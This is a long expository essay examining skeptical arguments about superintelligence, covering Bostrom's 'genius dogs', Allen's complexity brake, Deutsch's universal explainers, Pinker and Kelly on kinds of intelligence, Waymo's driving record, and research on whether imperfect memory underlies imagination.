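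Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, the message that started the mailing-list discussion, illustrated this with a thought experiment about twenty poodles. Trainers teach the dogs the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, by having each dog press something with its paw when it sees a colored light. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer and run them very fast. The dogs move back and forth along a tape and carry out the instructions written on it. When some get bored and make mistakes, the majority outvotes them, and the dissenters get a virtual electric shock. If the tape holds a program for a superintelligent mind, the group as a whole performs feats of genius.

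Bostrom later agreed with critics that the intelligence would belong to the whole system and not to the dogs, which are only hardware. Without the tape, the same poodles at the same speed would be no more intelligent than ordinary poodles.

A person with enough paper and patience can also carry out any program by hand. Yampolskiy reports that some experts regard the human level as special because this ability puts people on a par with a universal computer. But well-trained dogs can do the same. The relevant difference, if there is one, is that people can also write the program.

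In his second message of 1997, Bostrom suggested that a program for superintelligence might be surprisingly easy to write if hardware were unlimited. He thought it could be short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, if nobody minded how inefficient it was. It might, for example, simulate the evolution of life from the early Earth onward until something intelligent appeared. An ordinary person who knew a little programming could perhaps learn in less than a week how to set this up on an arbitrarily powerful computer. His idea does not specify how much hardware would be enough, and he admitted that such a program would be practically useless.

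### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected mainly that the software needed for a singularity didn't exist. They were answering Kurzweil, who had relied on the exponential growth of computing to forecast a singularity around 2045. In the passages that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, they wrote that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". People would also have to write much more capable software, and Allen and Greaves thought this required a scientific understanding of human cognition that barely existed. They argued that a singularity wasn't near, but didn't rule it out.

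In "The Singularity Isn't Near", Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expected scientific understanding of human cognition to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Faster computers don't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the subject itself.

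Kurzweil accepted the distinction between hardware and program. Without the right software, he wrote in *The Singularity* on the website Edge, "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He replied to Allen that the program can't be very complicated. The brain's design is contained in the genome, so it amounts to only tens of millions of bytes, and the brain gets its roughly 100 trillion connections by repeating the same patterns. But a short description can still be hard to find or understand, and evolution needed billions of years to arrive at this one.

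In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied instead that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. If that worked for a brain, it would avoid the complexity brake up to the human level. But the result would be a copy of a human mind, and the objection that speed alone is not enough would still apply, as in the example of Einstein and Davis's mediocre scientist.

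The effect of Allen's "complexity brake" depends on how quickly progress gets harder, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* objects that his claims are too qualitative to show whether progress will be too slow to produce a singularity by a given date. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam works through an example in which the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one about 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and the gains would keep shrinking until intelligence levelled off at twice that of the first machine.

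Naam's figures are based on every generation working for the same amount of time. If the machines also run a thousand times faster, each design gets a thousand times the work, and the same formula levels off at 2,000 times the first machine's intelligence. If the effort required instead doubles with each added unit of intelligence, the same speed-up adds only about ten units to a machine's designs. Difficulty that grows as in Naam's formula would therefore do little to limit a speed explosion, while exponentially growing difficulty would limit it strongly. Both calculations, however, treat longer thought as a substitute for better thought, contrary to the dog argument.

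Machine learning has weakened Allen and Greaves's case more than Kurzweil or Cannon did. Developers of modern AI build software without first working out how human cognition works. They choose a general design for a network and a measure of success, and a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well. Faster hardware makes larger searches of this kind practical, so it can help people find a better program even though it doesn't improve a finished one. Walsh's own article quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that earlier neural networks had not broken records in speech recognition because "they were not big enough", and Walsh adds that bigger networks need more processing power.

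Even with faster chips, people still had to invent the neural networks and the training methods, and they still have to choose what to train.

### The missing experience

Walsh's other answer is that intelligence, at least in humans, depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could shorten them. This answer doesn't explain Vinge's dog very well, because a dog that has lived for a thousand years has plenty of experience. It works better if only the dog's brain speeds up. At a millionfold speed-up, a thousand years of the dog's time would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would experience only what happened around it in those hours.

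A machine can get around part of this problem by learning from recordings. A computer can go through a record of events faster than the events happened, and engineers can divide a library among thousands of processors working at once. Pinker noted in the 2022 debate that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released two years earlier, learned from half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech. Walsh's doubt has turned out to be wrong about experience that people have already written down or filmed.

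Pinker gave the figure to contrast GPT-3 with children, who become good at language after about three years. GPT-3 therefore needed over 3,000 times as much language as a child would hear even if someone talked to the child without a break. He took this as evidence that the human mind doesn't work like GPT-3. The comparison also suggests that fast enough hardware can make up for a much less efficient way of learning, at least where there is enough material to learn from.

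Recordings don't contain everything a learner needs. Pinker mentioned that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, so children seem to need people who respond to them. A machine that learns by acting also has to wait for the results of its actions, unless it can practice in a game or a good simulation, where it can get years of practice in days. Outside games and simulations, more processors help only if someone can run many trials at the same time.

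### Yampolskiy's replies

Yampolskiy accepts that the dog argument is intuitive but doesn't trust the intuition, and he offers several reasons.

He points out that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would get a higher score. That is true, but it is a fact about the tests rather than about intelligence. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker observed that in the 1970s a few lines of code could already beat everyone at some parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but nobody thinks those programs were superintelligent.

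He also suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone trained it for thousands of years. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and better methods and longer training have helped people with learning disabilities whom others had given up on. These examples are a fair reason to be less sure of what a dog can't learn. But in each case a teacher already had the knowledge and found a way to teach it. Vinge's dog has no teacher, and neither would a machine trying to go beyond everything people know. Longer training might bring a pupil closer to the teacher's level, but that wouldn't show that anyone can reach a higher level alone.

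Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that dogs lack the brain structures for language. He answers that brain structure may be more flexible than it looks, since some people missing most of their brain have had nearly normal abilities, and patients can recover from serious damage as other parts of the brain take over. These cases show that human brain tissue, which grew according to human genes, can support human abilities even when arranged unusually. They are little evidence about what a dog's brain could do, especially since it has far fewer neurons.

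His most useful example is the Intel 286, a computer processor from the 1980s. It is too slow to recognize live speech, but it could if it ran fast enough. Speed alone can therefore add an ability, as it can in driving a car or catching a ball, where a correct answer that comes too late is worthless. But the example assumes that the speech-recognition program already exists. Given enough memory, the slow chip could run the program on a recording of the same speech overnight and produce the same words. The faster chip gains a practical ability but understands nothing that was beyond the slow one, so this is a case of weak superhumanity.

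Yampolskiy concludes that the argument will remain speculation until someone can experiment on an accurate digital dog. The same is true of his chess-playing dog. If the digital dog had a human insight after a thousand years, that would refute the argument's first premise, but if it didn't, people still wouldn't know whether a human-level machine would get stuck too.

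## The argument that there is no higher kind of intelligence to reach

The dog argument depends on the premise that some minds are of a higher kind than others. A person understands things the dog never will, so another mind might understand things no person ever will. Other skeptics accept that machines may think faster than people, remember more and make fewer mistakes, but deny that there is a higher kind of intelligence for a machine to reach.

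### Deutsch's universal explainers

The British physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argued this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch asked what kind of limit this could be and found only two possibilities:

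- The limit is one of speed or memory. Tools can then remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries and computers do now.
- The limit is of some other kind, and no tool could make up for it. Part of the world would then be inexplicable. Deutsch regards this as no better than believing in the supernatural, because someone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain had no reason to give up the Greek myths.

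David Deutsch concluded that people are universal explainers, minds that can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He expects any machine with general intelligence to be one too, and in his view no mind could explain more.

Deutsch discussed the hardware in more detail with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. He argued that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so other hardware can surpass it only in speed and memory. Any technology that makes a computer faster than a brain could also speed up human thought. He applied the same reasoning to specialized parts of the brain. If someone were born without the part that produces love or mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could take its place.

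Deutsch wrote in the book that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", in a passage on the singularity that a reader copied into the comments on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). He argued that machines would think in the same way as humans, only faster and with more working memory, and that artificial scientists and philosophers would never use a concept that people are inherently unable to understand. His view allows for what Vinge called weak superhumanity but rules out strong superhumanity.

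Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that one general-purpose computer can imitate any other. The argument's other claim, that people can understand everything, is philosophical, and Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute it. He defends it by asking anyone who proposes a limit on understanding to explain why the limit exists, as mathematicians did when they proved that some propositions are undecidable. Without an explanation, he thinks, such a limit is as arbitrary as the theory that a robot replaced his interviewer a minute ago.

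That is a reasonable demand, but failing to meet it doesn't show that there is no limit. A mind with a permanent blind spot would probably be unable to explain it, just as chimpanzees can't explain why they don't understand quantum theory. Deutsch's second possibility also treats what people can't explain as if it had no explanation at all. Another mind may be able to grasp an explanation that people can't, so the world could be perfectly explicable, though not to people.

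### What people can understand in principle and in practice

Patel cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked Deutsch whether those adults could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from those with brain damage. He thinks they lack the right ideas, not the right hardware, and he compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies in which identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replied that such studies can't control for everything that affects a child. Even if he is right, a universal explainer can live a whole life without understanding what the people around them understand, so we can infer little from universality about what a mind will actually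 do.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a similar complaint about Deutsch's claim that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". Häggström wrote that if universality guaranteed this, he could not lose at chess to the world champion Magnus Carlsen. A reader objected that Deutsch had never said universal explainers can't lose. The objection is fair, since Deutsch's argument is about what minds can understand, not who wins. But winning and losing are important too, and a machine that people could fully understand given a few centuries could still defeat them long before then.

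Some critics think a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. The universal computer of mathematical theory has unlimited memory and time, which people lack. Suppose a proof has ten billion steps, each of them easy. A person checking one step per second without sleeping would need 317 years and so could never finish, while a mind a million times faster would need less than three hours. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it, and can build a machine to check the proof.

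If a machine checks the proof, however, it isn't obvious that the person understands it. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Any understanding there belongs to the whole arrangement, as the genius of Bostrom's poodles did. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, but Einstein could read his notes and keep thinking with them, which a person who reads only the word "valid" on a screen can't do.

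People often claim a collective understanding of things that no individual fully understands. In a 1998 mailing-list debate that also included Finney (1998), Damien Sullivan remarked that no one person is said to understand a Boeing 747 fully. The knowledge is spread over thousands of engineers and their documents, yet we naturally say that people know how a 747 works. Somebody does understand each part, though, which might not be true of a theory that existed only inside a machine.

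Deutsch's suggestion that people could add the new hardware to their own brains is a better answer than the pencil. If thoughts passed freely between the old parts and the new ones, the person really would understand. But Vinge counted close links between people and computers among his routes to the singularity, so this person might be what he meant by superhuman. They might also be unable to explain their ideas to anyone without the same hardware, just as a physicist can't explain the mathematics of semiconductors to a five-year-old. In the 1998 debate, Vinge compared the change to the growth of a few-celled embryo into a child. That change is so great that calling the child an enhanced embryo is misleading. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the result a human being.

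Computing something is also different from understanding it. The Ackermann function can be defined in three lines, but its value at (5, 5) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone with unlimited paper and patience could compute that value and learn almost nothing, while someone else could see from the definition why the function grows so quickly without computing any such value. Deutsch would probably agree, because he treats the ability to explain as a matter of software, not hardware. But then it doesn't follow from the mathematics of universal computers that people are universal explainers, and his conclusion depends almost entirely on his rejection of the idea that the world is inexplicable.

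Altman asked Deutsch what would follow if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and explained why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. On his theory, it would show that the machine had become the equal of a person. To count against the theory, a machine would need to have an explanation that nobody could learn, however long they tried and whatever tools they used. No finite number of failed attempts to teach the explanation could prove that it was impossible to learn.

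### Pinker's Superman

Pinker also denies that there is a higher kind of intelligence, but he thinks no mind is fully general, whereas Deutsch thinks human minds are. In a 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets". He wrote that even Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, citing Einstein's belief that only a world government could save mankind.

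Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin objected that Pinker has long defended the general factor of intelligence, a statistic based on the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. If the factor measures something real, a machine might have much more of it than any person. In the second round of the debate with Aaronson, Pinker answered that the factor describes differences among people, within the narrow human range. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and no engineer could use it to design a supercar.

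Pinker also compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine a being that flies, has X-ray vision and is immensely strong, and would recognize one on sight. Machines already do all these things, using a different technology for each. But there is no single "superpower" behind them to increase, and athletes won't acquire one by taking more steroids. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is likewise something people have imagined that corresponds to no single thing in the world.

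Aaronson replied that if people could recognize a superintelligence, the idea makes sense and only its physical possibility is in doubt. His example was a mind as far beyond John von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He saw no reason to think that evolution had come near the physical limit. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply restricted the size of the human brain, and our ancestors did not need algebraic number theory to survive. He also imagined a nineteenth-century skeptic asking why a single device should send messages, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, tasks that seem unrelated but that one kind of machine now performs.

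The computer is a good answer to the Superman comparison because it shows that very different abilities can share one mechanism, though it doesn't show that the abilities people call intelligence share one. Aaronson's biological argument is a strong reason to doubt that humans are at the limit of what is physically possible, but it is weaker against Deutsch's position. A larger brain with more energy would have more speed and memory, which Deutsch already allows for. Only the point about ancestral needs suggests a different design, and a brain better suited to number theory might simply reach the same theorems sooner.

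Joseph Walker brought the two skeptics together in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said that manufacturers used to build special circuits to control washing machines, until it became cheaper to program a general-purpose chip. Pinker objected that nobody would try to run a modern video game on that chip. Deutsch also argued that a creative machine has to be general because nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. A machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity, he said, could never have invented nuclear power if it had been unable to think about uranium. Although Pinker expects only specialized gadgets, he conceded that such a machine might need unlimited access to knowledge. He objected only to letting it choose its own goals.

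### Pinker's example of driving

Pinker used self-driving cars to support his case. He wrote in 2022 that driving has a simple goal and only three things to control, yet AI still seemed "years if not decades away" from surpassing people at it. He argued that surpassing them at everything would be vastly harder. Aaronson thought the best prototypes, such as those of the American company Waymo, were already close to human drivers in safety.

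Waymo's record since then mostly favors Aaronson. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where data were limited, the cars did slightly worse than people. Smart Cities Dive notes that the figures cover 2021 to 2024, so the cars had a clear lead within about two and a half years of Pinker's forecast. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes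 the company's claim that it had avoided 841 injury crashes.

But crash rates don't measure everything a driver has to do. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year that safety problems had made Waymo halt freeway rides in California. People usually understand what a police officer blocking the road wants, even if they have never seen it done that way. Pinker was too pessimistic about routine driving, but he had some reason to warn that even a simple-looking task contains hard cases.

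He also said that progress in driving had come from engineers working on that problem, not from a machine with a high IQ. Waymo's cars fit this description, since they only drive. A car that crashes less often than people do still doesn't understand anything they can't, so neither Pinker nor Deutsch has to change his mind about higher kinds of intelligence.

### Kelly's many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic.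 Kelly expects engineers to invent many new kinds of mind, each strong in some ways and weak in others, because no design can be the best at everything.

This is a good reason to distrust graphs that show intelligence as a single rising line. But one mind can surpass another on every dimension even if the dimensions have no common scale, as an adult surpasses a toddler in arithmetic, vocabulary and planning. Some dimensions also matter more than others. A person with a notebook can keep track of thousands of acorns, but no tool has enabled a squirrel to write. Deutsch would say that the ability to explain is special because it lets people make up for the abilities they lack.

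The trade-offs Kelly describes depend on the resources available. A pocketknife is worse than a set of proper tools because it has to fit in a pocket. A data center doesn't have to be small, so its owner can install a separate program for each task and another to choose among them. More hardware can therefore improve a system's abilities on many dimensions at once, although Kelly is right that a specialist will usually do any one job with fewer resources.

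Kelly also argues that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence must have a limit, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We could be, but he gives no reason to expect it, and his own examples show that people are not at the maximum for memory or arithmetic. His list of possible minds includes one that could create a greater mind, which could create a still greater one. It is hard to see why "smarter than humans" should be meaningless if "greater" has a meaning here.

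Kelly and Deutsch also disagree about universal computers. Kelly points out that these computers are all equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in practice a slow answer may be useless. He was criticizing people who expect to build human minds in silicon, but the criticism applies equally to Deutsch's claim that brains and machines are equals.

### "Super-equipped" machines

A recent essay proposes replacing the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". It reviews what leading AI researchers have said about superhuman machines and finds that they keep mentioning faster processing, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge between copies, and self-improvement. It argues that these would give a machine better equipment for thinking, but not a new way of thinking. This is fair as a criticism of loose talk, and it resembles Vinge's old complaint about speculation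 that assumes only weak superhumanity.

The essay then claims that no higher kind of intelligence is possible. It defines intelligence as the ability to resolve "incoherence under constraint" and states that there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing this. On this view, a machine could use these modes faster or better than people do, but it could never discover a ninth.

**The essay asserts this list without proving it.** It mentions a "dimensional analysis" that is supposed to yield the eight modes, but refers readers to a longer paper instead of carrying it out. The parts it names don't obviously produce eight modes, since four operations (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganization) and three types of constraint (resource, informational and structural) would make twelve combinations. The essay's remaining defense is that its author can't imagine a ninth mode,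 but people would probably be unable to imagine a higher kind of intelligence even if one existed.

Even a complete list of modes would not show that a higher kind of intelligence is impossible. Every computer program consists of a few basic operations, yet some programs can do things that others can't. If dogs have all eight modes, two minds can share every mode and still differ as much as a dog and a person. If dogs lack some of them, evolution added modes at least once, and the essay would have to show why nothing could add another.

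The essay also suggests that an answer nobody could ever explain to people would be something other than intelligence, perhaps noise. But people can often check an answer without understanding it. If a machine designed a hundred drugs and all of them cured patients, nobody would call the designs noise, even if no chemist could follow the reasoning.

### The conflict with the dog argument

Vinge and Deutsch would agree that running a dog's mind faster would not give it human intelligence. Deutsch told Patel that a dog caught in a bush just shakes itself until it gets out, because it has no concept of making things worse for a while in order to get free. He also thinks that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone rearranged its neurons in enough detail, even though it has much less memory than a person. He attributes the difference between animals and people to the program their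 brains run, and he thinks there is no higher kind of intelligence above the human one.

Vinge thought there was at least one more step above human intelligence. He wrote in the 1998 debate that it would probably be as large as the step from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human. He thought copies of people running at high speed would not reach it, because even with endless time they would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint". Deutsch believes the human blueprint imposes no such limit on what people can understand.

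A skeptic therefore can't accept both arguments. The dog argument depends on a higher intelligence that is to a human-level machine what a person is to a dog, and Deutsch says there is no such thing. If he is right, calling a machine "only faster" is not much of an objection, because speed and memory would be the only lasting advantages one general mind could have over another, and better hardware supplies both. If the dog argument is right, a mind better than any human one is possible, and somebody might build it by finding a better program.

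Proponents rely on the possibility that a higher kind of intelligence exists and that fast human-level minds work out how to build it. Someone could argue that faster hardware won't produce a higher intelligence because either no higher kind exists, or one exists and speed doesn't lead to it. This avoids choosing between the two claims, but it leaves out the possibility that proponents rely on. If Deutsch is wrong that there is nothing higher to build, his reasons for thinking that people can understand anything, given time and tools, make this possibility more likely.

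## The argument that imagination depends on imperfect memory

The skeptics discussed so far treat extra memory as useful or, at worst, useless. Another argument treats a perfect memory as a handicap. On this view people can imagine things because they remember the past loosely, and a machine that stores everything exactly can't. In steps, the argument runs:

1. To imagine something, a mind has to generalize from what it remembers and recombine the parts.
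2. Exact recall gets in the way of generalizing and recombining.
3. Computers recall exactly.
4. So more memory will not give computers imagination.

The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Addis proposed a version of the argument's first step in 2007. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland made a scientific case for the second in 2017, though they were writing about good decisions, not imagination. The third is a common assumption about computers.

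Macroresilience's blog post *The Importance of Forgetting and Limited Memory* comes closest to combining them. It objects to the idea that Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, would help doctors by acting as a larger memory, and it compares a man who seemed unable to forget with a computer. But it is about human judgment and doesn't conclude that machines can't imagine.

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) conclude that computers can't imagine, but they don't base this on computers' exact memory. They argue that computers can only follow logic, that logic only restates what people already know, and that a machine that has never seen or felt anything can't form new images. They also quote Dyson's remark that creative thinking requires machines "that can make mistakes", which is close to the idea that imagination needs some imperfection.

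"Imperfect memory" can also mean limited capacity, loss of detail over time, or mixing up details from different events. Evidence that one of these helps imagination isn't evidence about the others.

### Funes and Shereshevsky

The best-known illustration is Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", in which a young man falls from a horse and afterwards remembers everything he perceives. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog seen from the front a minute later. The narrator describes him as "incapable of ideas of a general, Platonic sort". The story explains why a mind has to ignore some differences, but it isn't evidence for that claim, because Borges invented Funes's inability to generalize.

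The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a real case, the Russian journalist Solomon Shereshevsky, for many years. Luria read him long series of numbers, words and syllables, and Shereshevsky repeated them without error, sometimes fifteen years later. But he had great trouble understanding simple passages, especially poetry and metaphors, because of "images that kept rising to the surface of his mind". Macroresilience calls this the most striking example of perfect memory damaging intelligence.

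Later accounts cast doubt on the claim that Shereshevsky couldn't forget. Reed Johnson, who traced one of his relatives, reported in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that Shereshevsky had to make an effort to memorize things and practiced for hours for his stage performances. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) lists Luria's book among studies of people who typically use practiced techniques to remember long lists, and who remember their own lives no better than average.

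Even on Luria's account, the case supports only half of the argument's second step. Shereshevsky struggled with abstraction, but he had too many mental images. Luria reported that Shereshevsky could speed up his pulse by imagining himself running for a train. He was also one man with an unusual mind, in which sounds set off colors and tastes, so it is hard to know whether his memory caused his difficulties or whether both had the same cause.

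### Why forgetting can help

Richards and Frankland argued that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that keeping information is only a means to that end. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Forgetting Can Make You Smarter*, they write that forgetting reduces the influence of outdated information and prevents overfitting, which means matching past cases so closely that the result fails on new ones.

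The neuroscientist Maria Wimber told Knowable Magazine that someone who remembers every detail of being bitten by a dog in a park may not realize they should be careful with a different dog in a different park. In her example, a vaguer memory of being bitten by a dog is more useful. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a similar point in a passage that Macroresilience quotes, arguing that perfect memory would flourish only in a completely predictable world.

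Animal research supports the general idea. Ko and colleagues trained mice to fear a particular place. According to *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry* (2025), a commentary from the Italian neuroscience society (SINS), the brain circuits that held the memory gradually reorganized in a way that supported a more general version of it.

Losing detail can help a brain generalize, but it isn't the only way to generalize. A statistician can avoid overfitting by drawing a simple curve through the data, and can still keep the data. A mind with enough memory could likewise keep both the details and the general lesson. Generalizing is also only part of imagining. A vague memory of a dog attack is better for avoiding dogs, but a novelist who wants to describe the attack would rather have the details.

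In the early 1990s, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that limiting a small neural network's memory at first helped it learn from sentences with complicated grammar. The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he first cleared its memory every few words and then gradually let it remember more. Elman thought the early limit kept the network from settling on false solutions. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later trained similar networks that learned well without any such limit. Even in Elman's experiment, the successful network ended up with its full memory, so the result is about the order in which a learner should encounter material and doesn't show that a good memory is a lasting disadvantage.

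### Errors as a by-product of recombining

Schacter and Addis build on the theory of constructive memory, which holds that people remember an event by rebuilding it from stored parts instead of replaying a recording. They propose that people imagine future events through the same process, retrieving parts of past events and combining them in new ways. Because this process recombines parts so freely, it sometimes combines them wrongly, and the person remembers something that didn't happen. *Memory distortion* (Schacter, Guerin and St. Jacques, 2011) applies this idea to several common memory errors, which it attributes to processes that help memory work efficiently.

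According to the theory, a flexible memory produces both imagination and memory errors, so the errors aren't the source of imagination. If the theory is right, removing the errors wouldn't necessarily remove imagination.

In *Flexible Retrieval*, Carpenter and Schacter (2017) showed volunteers pictures of everyday scenes. One might show a person with a toy in a room with a white couch, and a later one a different person with the same toy in a room with a brown couch. A day or two later, the volunteers had to work out which two people belonged together by connecting the scenes through the toy. They also answered questions about background details, such as the color of the couch. To test the order of events, the researchers asked half of these questions before the volunteers made the connections and half afterwards.

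In the first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, this is how often they placed a detail from one scene in the other:

| | Before the connection test | After the connection test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes they connected correctly | 21% | 27% |
| Scenes they failed to connect | 22% | 21% |

Errors increased only after people had successfully connected the scenes. If muddled memories had helped them make the connection, their memories of the scenes they connected correctly should have been more muddled beforehand, but they weren't. Three further experiments showed the same pattern. The effect is small, as the paper acknowledges, and connecting two strangers through a toy is a modest use of the imagination, but the results are direct evidence that the mistakes result from recombining memories rather than making it possible.

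Other experiments compare people with one another. In *Linking creativity and false memory*, Thakral, Devitt and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers lists of related words, such as *sweet*, *honey* and *candy*, and then asked which words they had seen. People often chose a related word, such as *sugar*, that wasn't on the list. The volunteers also had eight minutes to think of uses for a brick. In two experiments with 52 people each, those who produced more uses, and more varied and detailed ones, also had more false memories, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.51. The correlations between false memories and the originality of the uses were only 0.30 and 0.17, too weak to be statistically reliable.

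False memories correlated more strongly with how many ideas people had than with how unusual those ideas were. People with more false memories also tended to remember more of the words that were on the lists (a correlation of 0.39 in both experiments), which would be surprising if bad memory were the source of the ideas. Some of this may reflect how freely people answer, since someone who ticks many words will get more right and more wrong.

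Training experiments are better evidence about causes. People thought of more new uses for objects after they briefly practiced recalling a past event in detail. Schacter says in Harvard Magazine's *Can Memory Be Related to Creative Cognition?* (2025) that the practice also increased activity in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering events. Thakral and colleagues report that the same practice led people to recall more words that hadn't been on a list. In another of their studies, people came up with fewer ideas when magnetic pulses temporarily disrupted the hippocampus. Both effects on the number of ideas are the opposite of what the imperfect-memory argument would suggest.

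### When forgetting does help creativity

Some experiments favor the argument. In 2010, the psychologist Benjamin Storm and his colleague Genna Angello gave people puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others, as *figure* goes with *eight*, *skate* and *stick*. Before the puzzles, the researchers taught them misleading associations. People who were more prone to forget competing memories while trying to recall something solved more of the puzzles. In 2014, Storm and Trisha Patel found that people who tried to think of new uses for an object forgot some of the uses they had just studied, and that those who forgot more tended to have more creative ideas.

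These people benefited from forgetting specific things that were getting in their way. A person stuck on a crossword clue can't forget a wrong answer at will, but a program can start again without access to its earlier attempts and keep a record of them elsewhere in case it turns out to be useful.

A false memory can also help directly. People who wrongly remember *sleep* from a list about beds and naps have the word in mind, which helps them if it is the answer to a later puzzle. They benefit because the list brought the word to mind, and it would presumably help just as much if they knew the word hadn't been on the list.

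### People who remember almost every day

If exact recall hinders imagination, people with extraordinary memories should find it harder to imagine things. A few people can say what happened to them on almost any date since childhood. One woman, asked about 19 October 1987, immediately answered that it was a Monday, the day of the stock market crash and of the cellist Jacqueline du Pré's death. When researchers can check such details, the details are right 97 percent of the time.

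Patihis and colleagues tested 20 of these people and 38 others of the same ages and sexes for false memories.

- **Word lists.** The people with exceptional memories falsely recognized 70.3 percent of the related words that weren't on the lists, and the others 70.8 percent. They did somewhat better on the words that were, recognizing 77 percent against 65 percent.
- **Misleading stories.** Everyone saw photographs of two crimes and then read accounts with six false details. The people with exceptional memories later accepted more of these details, 2.65 on average against 1.92. When the researchers asked whether they had actually seen them in the photographs, the difference disappeared.
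- **A film that doesn't exist.** Twenty percent of them, and 29 percent of the others, said they had seen footage of United Flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001. There is no such footage.

Even the best human memories of everyday life on record therefore seem to be constructed. This fits Schacter and Addis's theory, but it makes the second step hard to test on people, because nobody has yet found a person whose recall is exact.

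The same people also scored higher than the others on questionnaires about vivid fantasies and becoming absorbed in experiences. A tendency to fantasize isn't the same as an ability to invent, but these results don't suggest that remembering so much had limited their imagination. Remembering so much can still be unpleasant. The first person whom researchers studied for this ability described her remembering as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting", according to the review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*.

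False memories don't always mean that the original memory is gone. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, gives three explanations for why misleading accounts change what people report. The new information may overwrite the old, it may exist alongside the old and come to mind more easily, or people may remember both and forget which came from where. Under the last two explanations, a person could still have a detailed memory of the original and make the mistake.

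### What amnesia does to imagination

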